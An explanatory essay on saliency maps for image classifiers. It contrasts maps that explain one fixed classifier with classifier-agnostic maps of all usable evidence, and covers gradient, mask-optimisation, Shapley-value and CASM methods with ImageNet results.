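# Saliency maps for one classifier and saliency maps for any classifier

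## Two questions a saliency map can answer

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score meant to show how much it matters to a machine-learning system's classification of the image. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map laid over the image. They use the maps to check whether a system relies on sensible evidence and to find objects that nobody has outlined by hand. An older use of "saliency" in computer vision refers to a separate problem, predicting where people will look.

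An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of K possible labels. The standard version of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels, so a classifier trained on it returns 1,000 numbers. The last step in most networks is a softmax, which exponentiates the raw scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so that the results add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. A typical output might be 0.92 for "beagle", 0.05 for "basset" and close to 0 for everything else. These numbers don't show which part of the image led to the 0.92.

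*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced one of the earliest methods for measuring how much each pixel affects a label's score. If a classifier multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is more complex, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which is the rate at which the label's score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

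### Keeping and deleting pixels

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that a linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot show what matters in a particular image. They proposed deleting parts of the image and observing the output instead. A robin detector should keep detecting a robin until the deletion removes the robin.

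A mask makes this precise. Write x for the image and m for a grid of the same height and width, with a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, where 1 marks a salient pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Two new images follow:

- the masked-in image, m⊙x, which has only the salient pixels left;
- the masked-out image, (1−m)⊙x, which has everything except the salient pixels.

Take a strip of four grey pixels, x = (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4), and the mask m = (1, 1, 0, 0). The masked-in strip is (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0) and the masked-out strip is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4). (The sign convention varies between papers. In Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks, 0 marks the pixels to remove.)

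To turn this into a saliency map, a computer searches for a mask m that marks few pixels but has a large effect on the classifier. Let f_c be the classifier's score for label c, and let λ be the penalty for marking a pixel. The deletion version minimises λ·(sum of m) + f_c((1−m)⊙x) to find a small region whose removal greatly lowers the score. The preservation version minimises λ·(sum of m) − f_c(m⊙x) to find a small region that keeps the score high on its own. Without the penalty, the search could mark the whole image.

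The two searches can return quite different regions. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the results the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region, and illustrate them with a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is tiny and contains parts of one seal's face, including whiskers. From that region alone, the classifier predicts "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the evidence for seals.

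The deleted region also has to be filled with something. Multiplying by zero makes it a constant colour, while other methods blur it or fill it with noise. Any of these fills can itself affect the classifier's score. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a region painted green, which a classifier may treat as grass, raising its score for animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Even so, the basic idea is very general. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise the effect.

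### Two copies of one picture

All the formulas so far contain f, a particular trained classifier. Dabkowski and Gal describe why someone might care about a particular classifier. Suppose polar bears are the only animals photographed on snow in a dataset. A classifier can then label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow instead of the bear. Its accuracy would be perfect, so we would discover the problem only by looking at which pixels it uses.

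But there is another thing to ask about the same photograph, which is where the evidence lies. The snow is evidence, given this dataset, and so is the bear, whether or not the classifier at hand makes any use of it. So there are two questions:

1. Which regions does this classifier use?
2. Which regions could any classifier for the task use?

A fixed-classifier saliency map answers the first question. It depends on one trained classifier whose weights do not change. A classifier-agnostic saliency map answers the second question. For the snow detector, the first map marks only the snow, and the second also marks the bear.

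*Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) illustrates the difference between the two questions with a hypothetical dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies of a smaller picture, side by side. A classifier can learn the same things from either half, so one classifier, f, can use only the left half and another, f′, only the right half, with exactly the same accuracy.

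Deleting the object from the left copy makes the output of f collapse and leaves the output of f′ unchanged. A search for the smallest damaging mask for f will therefore mark the object on the left and leave the right copy blank, since marking anything there would add a penalty of λ per pixel without affecting f's output. For f′, the search will mark only the object on the right. A mask that works against both classifiers must cover the object in both copies. Żołna and colleagues derive this solution when they score a mask against all classifiers, weighted by how well each performs.

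| Question | Left copy | Right copy |
|---|---|---|
| What does f use? | object marked | blank |
| What does f′ use? | blank | object marked |
| What could any classifier use? | object marked | object marked |

Each of the three maps is a correct answer to its own question but a wrong answer to another. Someone who took the bottom row as a description of f would believe that f depends on the right copy, when f would return the same numbers if that copy were replaced with anything else. Someone who took the top row as a guide to where the evidence lies would miss half of it. Refining the maps would not fix either mistake, because both come from using a correct map to answer the wrong question.

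A third classifier could score each half separately and return the higher score. Deleting one copy of the object would leave its output unchanged, so its smallest destroying region covers both copies, as in the bottom row of the table, but its smallest sufficient region covers just one. A map that marks both copies may therefore show what one particular classifier uses or what any classifier could use, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone.

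Żołna and colleagues call this an extreme case. In ordinary photographs, two equally good classifiers are unlikely to use entirely separate sets of pixels, but their maps will still differ if the sets overlap only partly. How much they differ in practice has to be measured.

### Who has drawn the distinction

Żołna and colleagues favour the second question, but they acknowledge that classifier-agnostic maps are "no longer suitable" for analysing the inner workings of a specific network. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) drew the same distinction in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained maskers, networks that produce a mask for any image in one pass, first against one fixed classifier and then against a pool of classifiers that kept learning. They wrote that the two settings address "fundamentally different notions of saliency".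 A map from the second setting is meant to identify every region that a hypothetical classifier might find salient, and so "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier". They nevertheless scored both kinds of map on the same benchmarks.

Much of the literature does not address this issue. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) complain that there is still no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and they sort users' questions along two axes. One separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and the other separates "Why husky?" from "Why dog?". The scheme is useful, but its measures all start from a given pretrained classifier. Each of these questions also leaves open whether the user is asking about that classifier or about the evidence in the picture.

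Outside images, researchers have had a closely related dispute for years about Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its input features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. Researchers disagree about what to assume about the features not yet revealed. An "observational" calculation fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, while an "interventional" calculation fills them in independently of the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the interventional version is true to the model, the observational version is true to the data, and neither is right in general.

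The two-copies dataset shows how closely this resembles the choice between saliency maps. Suppose each half is one feature, and let μ be the average score that f, the left-half classifier, gives across the dataset. In the interventional calculation, revealing the right half doesn't change the expected output of f, so the left half gets all the credit, f(x) − μ, and the right half gets zero. In the observational calculation, revealing either half also reveals the other, because they are identical. Whichever half is revealed first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each half (f(x) − μ)/2, even though f doesn't use the right half.

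Chen and colleagues found the same thing in real health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had no importance under the interventional values but some under the observational values, because it correlates with features the model does use. Which is better depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they found the interventional ranking far more useful, because changing the top-ranked features lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster. For a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, the observational ranking did better. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, it recovered more of the 40.

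Observational values are only partly classifier-agnostic, because they still start from one trained model and spread credit from the features it uses to others that correlate with them. A feature that predicts the label but is independent of everything the model uses would get no credit. A fully classifier-agnostic map would have to include that feature, because another classifier could use it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who have a model's predictions but cannot run the model on new inputs, and notes that only explanations true to the data are available in that case.

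### Classifier-agnostic, model-agnostic, class-agnostic

"Classifier-agnostic" describes what a saliency map is about. Such a map does not explain any particular classifier, and it should not change if the deployed classifier is replaced with another that does the same task.

"Model-agnostic" describes how a method gets its information. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use the term for methods that treat a model as a black box, for instance by altering inputs and recording how the outputs change. The same procedure then works on a neural network or a decision tree, but it explains only the model it is applied to, so it gives fixed-classifier saliency. For example, Dabkowski and Gal describe their method as model-agnostic, and they trained a separate masker for each of three classifiers, whereas a classifier-agnostic method would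 need only one set of maps. The maps for AlexNet, the oldest of the three classifiers, were stronger and slightly larger than the others.

A class-agnostic method needs only the image, whereas many methods also need the label to explain and produce one map for "dog" and another for "ball". *Contrastive learning of Class-agnostic Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) also uses no image labels in training, and produces a single map that separates foreground from background. A class-agnostic method can answer either of the two questions. Phang and colleagues gave their maskers no label in either setting, so their fixed-classifier maps are class-agnostic but not classifier-agnostic.

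A map requested for a particular label may not depend on that label. According to *CASE* (2025), common methods such as Grad-CAM, which builds a map from a late layer of the network, often highlight nearly the same regions when the user switches to a different label. Dabkowski and Gal had a similar problem during training. When they always supplied the correct label, their masker learned to ignore it and mask the dominant object. The label affected the mask only after they supplied a false label 30% of the time and penalised any pixels marked in those cases.

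Even specialists mix the terms up. Phang and colleagues clearly separate the two notions of saliency, but elsewhere in the same paper they call the maps of Żołna and colleagues "model-agnostic". An earlier draft by Żołna and colleagues introduces the method as "class-agnostic". The method does have that property, since its masker takes no label and works on kinds of object absent from its training data, but it is a different property from the one in their title.

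## The view that a map must explain the classifier in use

People usually want a saliency map to learn why one trained classifier made a decision. Fong and Vedaldi define the aim of saliency as finding the regions a black box uses to produce its output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) describes the task as measuring how far each input is "responsible" for the output, and notes that the reasons for an algorithm's conclusion can become a legal or ethical matter. In *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) require explanations to reflect the model's own reasoning, not just sound plausible.

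On this view, explaining a decision means describing what produced it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and never looks at the patient's blood test. The blood test may contain excellent evidence of pneumonia, but it played no part in the diagnosis, so it was not one of the doctor's reasons. Similarly, a region of a photograph that a classifier ignores is not part of the explanation for its decision, however informative the region is.

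### No credit for unused pixels

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this idea into a formal requirement. They study attributions, which divide a network's output among its input features, and they compare each input with a neutral baseline such as a black image. Two of their rules, both under the name "sensitivity", matter here:

- Rule (a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.
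- Rule (b): if the network's output does not depend mathematically on a feature, that feature must get a score of zero.

In the dataset where every image consists of two identical copies, the left-half classifier f returns the same numbers whatever the right half contains, so rule (b) requires every pixel in the right half to score zero. A map that marks the object in both copies breaks the rule if someone offers it as an explanation of f. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split a prediction into contributions from each feature, still lists rule (b) among its axioms.

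Work based on formal logic leads to much the same rule. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) defines a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Once the features in one of those sets are fixed, the irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction. The paper argues that there is no reason to include such a feature in an explanation.

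Anyone who can run the classifier can also test explanations of this kind. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to changed inputs, and they measure its faithfulness by how often the rule is wrong. For one photograph of a truck, another method's map highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi obscured a box around the bumper, the classifier's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper, though part of the truck, wasn't helping this classifier to recognise it.

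Their own method produced a stranger map for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", marking a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They then obscured parts of the image by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They suggest this is because ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. A map marking the jar would have looked more sensible but described the classifier less accurately.

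### From gradients to optimised masks

Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the classifier's raw score for a label, before the softmax. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so the gradient has three entries per pixel. The map shows the largest of their three magnitudes, so a pixel with entries 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a value of 0.7.

If the classifier ignores a pixel, the gradient there is zero, so this method obeys rule (b). But it can break rule (a), as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the single-input network f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1−x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. An input of 2 therefore gives a different output from a baseline of 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Similarly, a classifier that is already certain may have almost no gradient at the pixels that made it certain.

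The proposed remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Since x changes by 2, its score is 1, the whole change in output.

Optimised masks take a different route and delete whole regions. Fong and Vedaldi begin with a small circular deletion in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the score. They then compute how the score would change if each value in the mask changed slightly, adjust the mask and repeat, 300 times in all. Because the search only rewards a lower score, it can find loopholes. For a photograph of a cup, it drew swirls along the rim that stopped the classifier from recognising the cup without removing it. Researchers disagree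 about whether such adversarial masks are errors, but Fong and Vedaldi wanted to describe the classifier under normal conditions, so they made four changes:

- They blur the deleted regions, since a constant colour or noise more easily creates sharp artificial edges.
- They search over a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it to the size of the image.
- They penalise differences between neighbouring values in the mask.
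- They shift the image by a few pixels at random, so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment.

To check the result, they reduced the masks to simple shapes and applied these to 5,000 images. Blurring the area inside the shapes, or replacing it with noise or a constant colour, quickly lowered the scores, although the search for the masks had used only blur.

Awkwardly, users of this method have to choose how heavily to penalise the mask's size. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this choice by fixing the area in advance. For each area, its method finds the smooth mask that gives the highest score for the masked-in image. It then reports the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level.

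### Keeping a prediction and destroying it

The smallest sufficient region of Dabkowski and Gal allows a confident classification on its own, and removing their smallest destroying region prevents one. The two-copies images show how both regions depend on the way a classifier combines its evidence. Write L for the object in the left copy and R for the object in the right copy, and take three classifiers:

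| Classifier | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the left half | L | L |
| Accepts either half | L or R | L and R together |
| Requires both halves | L and R together | L or R |

The classifier that requires both halves reverses the pattern of the one that accepts either. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a general version of this relationship. Every minimal destroying set contains at least one feature from each minimal sufficient set, because otherwise some sufficient set would survive the deletion and preserve the prediction. The converse also holds. In an example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) that matches the last row of the table, features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together, and freeing either one allows the prediction to change.

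The theorem assumes that a sufficient set of features guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Saliency methods test only a few ways of filling in those other features, so the relationship is approximate for them.

The region that preserves a prediction can be smaller or larger than the region whose removal destroys it. In Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals, the destroying region was much larger. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by contrast, reports that deletion generally gives sparser maps than preservation. Phang and colleagues trained maskers against a fixed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On average, a masker trained only to preserve the prediction marked 11.2% of the image, one trained only to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the masked-out image marked 57.8%, and one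 trained to do both marked 35.5%. They tuned each masker separately for how well it located objects, which may account for part of the difference in size.

Phang and colleagues write the general masking objective, which covers most of these methods, as a sum to minimise:

λ_out·L_out((1−m)⊙x) + λ_in·L_in(m⊙x) + λ_size·(sum of m) + λ_smooth·TV(m)

Each λ is a weight that the user chooses, and each L is a loss computed from the classifier's output for the image in brackets. Each term rules out a different bad mask:

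- The masked-out loss is high if the classifier can still recognise the object after the deletion. Without this term, the search could stop at a scrap such as the seal's whiskers and leave the rest of the evidence unmarked.
- The masked-in loss is high if the classifier can't recognise the object from the marked region alone. Without it, a mask could disrupt the prediction without containing enough evidence to support it.
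- The size penalty stops the search from marking the whole image, which would satisfy both losses.
- The smoothness penalty, TV or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring values in the mask, and so discourages speckled patterns that fool the classifier.

On a strip of four pixels, the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are the same size. The first changes value once and the second three times, so their total variations are 1 and 3.

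Dabkowski and Gal use all four terms. Their masked-out loss is the label's remaining probability raised to the power 0.3. Reducing that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers their loss by about 0.19 before weighting, whereas a loss equal to the probability itself would fall by only about 0.01. Removing more evidence can therefore still lower their loss substantially after the prediction has failed.

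### Training a network to produce the masks

Optimising a mask for every image is slow, and Dabkowski and Gal argue that the masks also overfit to the image instead of capturing the classifier's general behaviour. They trained a masker on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same objective for all of them, and it processes more than a hundred images per second.

The masker is a U-Net, a network that condenses an image into coarse features and then rebuilds the detail. A ResNet-50 with frozen weights produces the coarse features. At each position in the coarsest layer, the masker compares the local features with a learned list of numbers that represents the requested label, and it weakens the features that don't match. Later layers refine the result into a mask at a quarter of the image's resolution, which a final step enlarges.

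Several safeguards make adversarial masks less likely. Each time the training procedure deletes a region, it fills it at random with either a strong blur of the original image or a random colour with noise, with equal probability. A pattern that works with only one fill will often fail. The smoothness penalty and the mask's low resolution make fine patterns harder to produce. Dabkowski and Gal also think that using a single masker for every image helps, because the network can't easily learn a separate adversarial pattern for each one. They accept that it could still learn adversarial masks in theory.

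The trained masker is fast because it runs without access to the classifier. This is a drawback for someone who wants to explain the classifier, since the map is a prediction of what the classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masker might have biases of its own. They trained another masker from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and again got clear masks. This shows that the method doesn't depend on a pre-trained network, but a clear mask can still misdescribe a classifier. They also trained maskers for three different classifiers, and the maps for AlexNet differed visibly from the other two sets, which is better evidence that the maps reflect the classifier.

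### SEAMS, a method from 2026

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) returns to optimising a separate mask for each image. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that preserves a chosen output of a frozen network. The output can be the probability of one label or the network's internal summary of the whole image.

SEAMS gives each pixel a positive number and rescales the numbers so that their average equals a budget, α. It then lowers any number above 1 to 1. With α = 0.5, the numbers (3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are rescaled to (1.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and the final mask is (1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). Raising one pixel's number lowers the other pixels' rescaled numbers, which pushes most values close to 0 or 1. The budget starts at 0.25, and the search can change it.

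To test a mask, SEAMS fills the unmarked area with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a rotated, recoloured and otherwise distorted copy. It then randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image before passing it to the network. The loss is the squared difference between the new output and the original output, plus a size penalty of 2α. SEAMS uses no masked-out loss or smoothness penalty, and relies largely on the random changes to discourage fragile patterns. The full search takes 2,000 steps, or about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

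On ten images and four networks, the resulting masks for a single label had average budgets of 1% to 1.7% of the image. With a blurred background, the label kept an average probability of 0.85 to 0.96. In a photograph of a sundae, one network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown drizzle.

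In a larger comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and estimated the rest from their neighbours. ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, gave the correct label an average probability of 74.2% with SEAMS and 56.4% with the next best method. This lead is less impressive in light of a control experiment on a smaller network, where SEAMS scored 58.8% and a random scatter of pixels scored 51.6%. Random pixels did well because the estimation step can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly spread samples.

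The most relevant results for the fixed-classifier view come from running SEAMS on two networks of different designs, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks from repeated runs on the same network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Between the two networks, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.33, so the disagreement is far larger than the noise in the search. Separately, masks from a trained network and from the same network with random weights had a correlation of 0.28, though they overlapped even less than the masks from the two trained networks did. A map made for one classifier can therefore be a poor description of another that recognises the same objects.

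However, a region that one network selects may be enough for the other to classify the image. When ConvNeXt-Tiny received the pixels that SEAMS had chosen for ViT-S/16, it gave the correct label an average probability of 53.6%, compared with 43.9% for the random scatter. Different masks therefore don't prove that two classifiers depend on entirely different evidence. Several regions might be enough for each classifier, even if the easiest one to mark differs between them.

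Another weakness of SEAMS is that its results depend on the fill. On the ten test images, replacing the blurred background with plain grey cut the average probability from 0.93 to 0.68, and the probability for one spaniel from 0.93 to 0.34. SEAMS is also less good at finding the pixels whose removal destroys a prediction, which is unsurprising because it has no masked-out loss. When Trędowicz and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, three of the nine other methods lowered ViT-B/16's confidence more effectively.

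### The objection that these maps miss evidence

Żołna and colleagues object that a map of what one model uses does not identify all the evidence in an image. People who hold the fixed-classifier view can accept this without considering it a fault. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a doctor who receives a network's recommendation along with the part of the scan that led to it. This helps the doctor understand the network's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. Suppose the scan shows two lesions and the network responded to only one. If the map marks both, the doctor will think the network took the second lesion into account, and may not give it the extra attention it needs.

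This reply excuses a map only for leaving out evidence that the classifier doesn't use. Maps of sufficient regions often leave out evidence that it does use. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark one strawberry or a few, because these are enough to preserve the output. Trędowicz and colleagues say that this is "not a limitation" but a consequence of looking for sufficient evidence. They are right about sufficiency, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the other strawberries. If someone covered the marked ones, the classifier might well recognise the rest.

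Such backups are common in ordinary photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch is enough for a classification, but removing the patch doesn't reduce the classifier's confidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for minimal sets of patches that allow a confident classification. It found about two per image when the sets could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. The paper concludes that a single saliency map only partly shows how the classifier decides. It proposes a diagram that shows several sufficient sets and how the confidence changes as patches are removed.

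This remedy still explains only one classifier. It would show both halves of the two-copies image for the classifier that accepts either half, but it would still leave the right half blank for f.

A harder problem is deciding when a classifier has ignored something. The answer is known by construction in the two-copies example, but in a real deep network almost every pixel can change the score slightly, so rule (b) alone would exclude very little. In practice, the size penalty or a fixed area determines how much influence a region needs to be included in the map. The boundary between used and unused evidence therefore depends partly on a setting someone has to choose. This is a reason to report the setting, but not to add regions that only other classifiers use.

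Chen and colleagues raise a different difficulty. If someone removes a sensitive feature from a model's inputs, the model may still depend on it indirectly through correlated features. Under rule (b), the missing feature gets no credit, so an explanation of the model alone could hide a bias. A defender of the rule can answer that the explanation correctly identifies the substitute features, and that a separate analysis of the data can show what they stand for. Chen and colleagues mention correlation analysis as another way to find such substitutes. In most cases, they also recommend explanations that are true to the model, because people usually want to understand the model.

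## The view that a map should show everything a classifier could use

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still rely on different parts of an image, as the two-copies dataset shows. Żołna and colleagues conclude that a map for either one alone is incomplete. Their definition requires a saliency map to mark every pixel that helps classification, so they look for the pixels whose removal would confuse a classifier not specified in advance.

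Proponents of this view start by comparing losses. A classifier's loss is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. Two classifiers with the same average loss on the original images may also have the same loss when each is tested with the masks that damage it most, even though the two sets of masks cover different pixels. The classifiers' performance then gives no reason to prefer either set, but if a pixel either helps classification or doesn't, at least one set must be wrong.

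They use medicine as an example, arguing that a map of a medical image has to show every region that could influence the diagnosis, including regions that a particular classifier ignores. In the earlier case of the scan with two lesions, a doctor who uses the map to decide where to look could miss one lesion if the map is of a network that responds only to the other.

This argument has a gap, because a region can predict the label in a dataset without having anything to do with the illness. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, which prints a code in the corner of each image. A classifier could use the code, so a complete classifier-agnostic map would mark it along with the lesions. Żołna and colleagues did all their experiments on ImageNet, so they offer no evidence on how often this would happen in medicine.

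### From one classifier to a weighted average

Żołna and colleagues train a masker, so m now stands for a function that takes an image x and returns a mask m(x). If the classifier f is fixed, the best masker is the one that maximises this score:

S(m, f) = average over the training images of [ℓ(f((1−m(x))⊙x), y) + R(m(x))]

Here y is the image's correct label, ℓ is the classifier's loss on the masked-out image, and R lowers the score of masks that cover too much. A masker therefore scores well if its masks are small but still give f a high loss.

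The classifier-agnostic version replaces this score with its expected value over all possible classifiers, E_f[S(m, f)]. The expected value is a weighted average, in which the weight of each classifier is its posterior probability given the training data D and the masker:

p(f | D, m) ∝ p(f)·exp(−L(m, f))

The factor p(f) is a classifier's weight before any data come in, and Żołna and colleagues assume it is the same for every classifier. L(m, f) is the classifier's average loss on the masked-out images. Classifiers that still do well on these images get the most weight.

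An example shows why this dependence on the masker matters. Suppose the only classifiers are the left-half f and the right-half f′ of the two-copies example, and that both normally have a loss of 0.1. A masker that covers only the left object reduces f to guessing among 1,000 labels, which raises its loss to 6.9. The loss of f′ stays at 0.1. The weights are then proportional to exp(−6.9) = 0.001 and exp(−0.1) = 0.905, so f′ has 99.9% of the total weight. Raising the loss of f therefore adds almost nothing to the masker's score, and the masker can score well only by covering the right object too.

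Nobody can compute this average for real networks. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and every setting of them is a different classifier. The posterior probabilities also change whenever the masker changes, so the calculation would have to start again after each training step.

### Training the classifier and the masker together

Żołna and colleagues approximate the average by training both networks at once. They begin with a ResNet-50 that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, a new masker, and a pool that contains only that classifier. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

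1. Adjust the classifier slightly to lower its loss, counting clean images and masked-out images equally.
2. Add the adjusted classifier to the pool.
3. Draw one classifier, g, from the pool. The newest has a 50% chance, and the older ones share the other 50% equally. If there are 25 older ones, each has a 2% chance.
4. Adjust the masker slightly to raise its score against g.
5. Thin the pool by a set rule, so that it doesn't grow without limit.

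Steps 1 and 4 are ordinary gradient steps. Step 1 is θ_f ← θ_f − η_f·∇L(m, f) and step 4 is θ_m ← θ_m + η_m·∇S(m, g), where θ stands for a network's weights and η for a small step size. The signs differ because step 1 should lower the classifier's loss and step 4 should raise the masker's score.

The justification for using this sequence of classifiers is an earlier finding that gradient descent with small steps on random batches of data roughly samples from the posterior distribution. The successive versions of the classifier can then stand in for "all classifiers", and a single draw gives a rough estimate of the expected score. However, they are all versions of one network, so they include only some of the classifiers the formula describes.

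As written, the formula for L uses only masked-out images, but Żołna and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that mixing in clean images worked better. They think the clean images keep the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs, while the masked-out images push it to find evidence it had not used before. If the masker first covers the heads of dogs, for example, the classifier has to recognise headless dogs and may learn to use their legs and tails, which the masker must cover next. This contest resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

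The masker's encoder is a ResNet-50 that shares its weights with the classifier, and its decoder combines features from several encoder layers into a mask. The masker can therefore use whatever the encoder learns from step 1.

### Entropy and the size of the mask

The formula for S rewards a masker for raising the classification loss. In early trials, Żołna and colleagues found that this reward produced masks with adversarial artefacts, so they switched to entropy. For probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy is −Σ p_k·ln(p_k). It is zero when the classifier gives one label a probability of 1 and highest when every label is equally likely.

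To see why the choice matters, take a photograph of a beagle and a classifier with just three labels. Two masks might lead to these predictions:

| Prediction for the masked-out image | Classification loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| beagle 1%, basset 98%, cat 1% | 4.6 | 0.11 |
| beagle, basset and cat 33.3% each | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The first mask has the higher loss, but it has only switched the prediction to another breed, and most of the dog may still be visible. The second mask has the higher entropy, which requires removing the evidence for dogs in general.

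With this change, the score becomes the average of H(f((1−m(x))⊙x)) − λ·(sum of m(x)), where H is the entropy and λ is the penalty for marking a pixel. There is no smoothness penalty and no masked-in loss. The area penalty applies only once the classifier gives the masked-out image a different label from the original. Żołna and colleagues say this avoids a problem with small objects that Fong and Vedaldi had noticed in their own method.

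They chose λ so that the masks would mark about half of each image on average. A smaller λ would have given larger maps of "everything a classifier could use", so the boundary between useful and useless evidence is partly a choice here too, as it is for maps of a fixed classifier.

### Results on ImageNet

Żołna and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. They set each pixel of the mask to 1 if its value was at least the mask's average and to 0 otherwise, kept the largest connected region and drew the tightest box around it. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with a labelled box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The localisation error is the share of images without a correct box.

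Their method, CASM, had a localisation error of 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same architecture trained against a fixed classifier. Ten training runs of CASM from different random starting points all had errors between 36.0% and 36.3%, so luck doesn't explain the difference. On the official ImageNet measure, which also requires the right label, the error was 48.6% for CASM and 62.7% for the fixed-classifier version.

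They compared five rules for thinning the pool. In the code that Żołna and colleagues released, the fixed-classifier baseline is simply one of these rules:

| Classifiers kept in the pool | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| The original only (the fixed-classifier baseline) | 53.5% |
| The original and the latest | 41.3% |
| The latest only | 36.5% |
| One from every 1,000 steps | 36.2% |
| One from every 100 steps (CASM) | 36.1% |

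In the last two rules, the algorithm removes a random classifier whenever the pool reaches 30. Nearly all of the improvement comes from letting the classifier keep learning. Using its older versions as well lowers the error by only another 0.4 points, little more than the spread between repeated runs. It is surprising that a single classifier that changes during training does almost as well, because the method's stated aim is to cover many classifiers at once.

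Keeping the original classifier makes the boxes worse, possibly because the second rule gives it more weight than the formula would. The original never trains on masked-out images, so it should have a high loss on them and get little weight under the formula, but the second rule pairs the masker with it in half of all steps.

Two further comparisons show what the gain depends on:

| Version | Original classifier only | Latest only | One from every 100 steps |
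|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, shared encoder | 53.5% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| Classification loss, shared encoder | 75.9% | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| Entropy, separate encoders | 55.5% | 47.2% | 46.8% |

Entropy makes a large difference with a fixed classifier and almost none with a changing one, probably because a changing classifier can learn to resist masks that merely switch its prediction. Whether the encoder is shared matters more for interpreting the main result. Moving from the fixed classifier to the pool lowers the error by 17.4 points with a shared encoder, but by only 8.7 points with separate encoders. Some of the gain may therefore come from better features that the masker gets through the shared encoder as the classifier trains, rather than from the broader notion of saliency.

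Żołna and colleagues also tested the masks on classifiers that were not used in training. They used 20 ResNet-50s trained from different random starting weights and 17 public networks of several designs. All of them were more accurate on CASM's masked-in images than on the baseline's, so the regions that CASM keeps are also useful to classifiers outside its training pool.

### Kinds of object the masker has never seen

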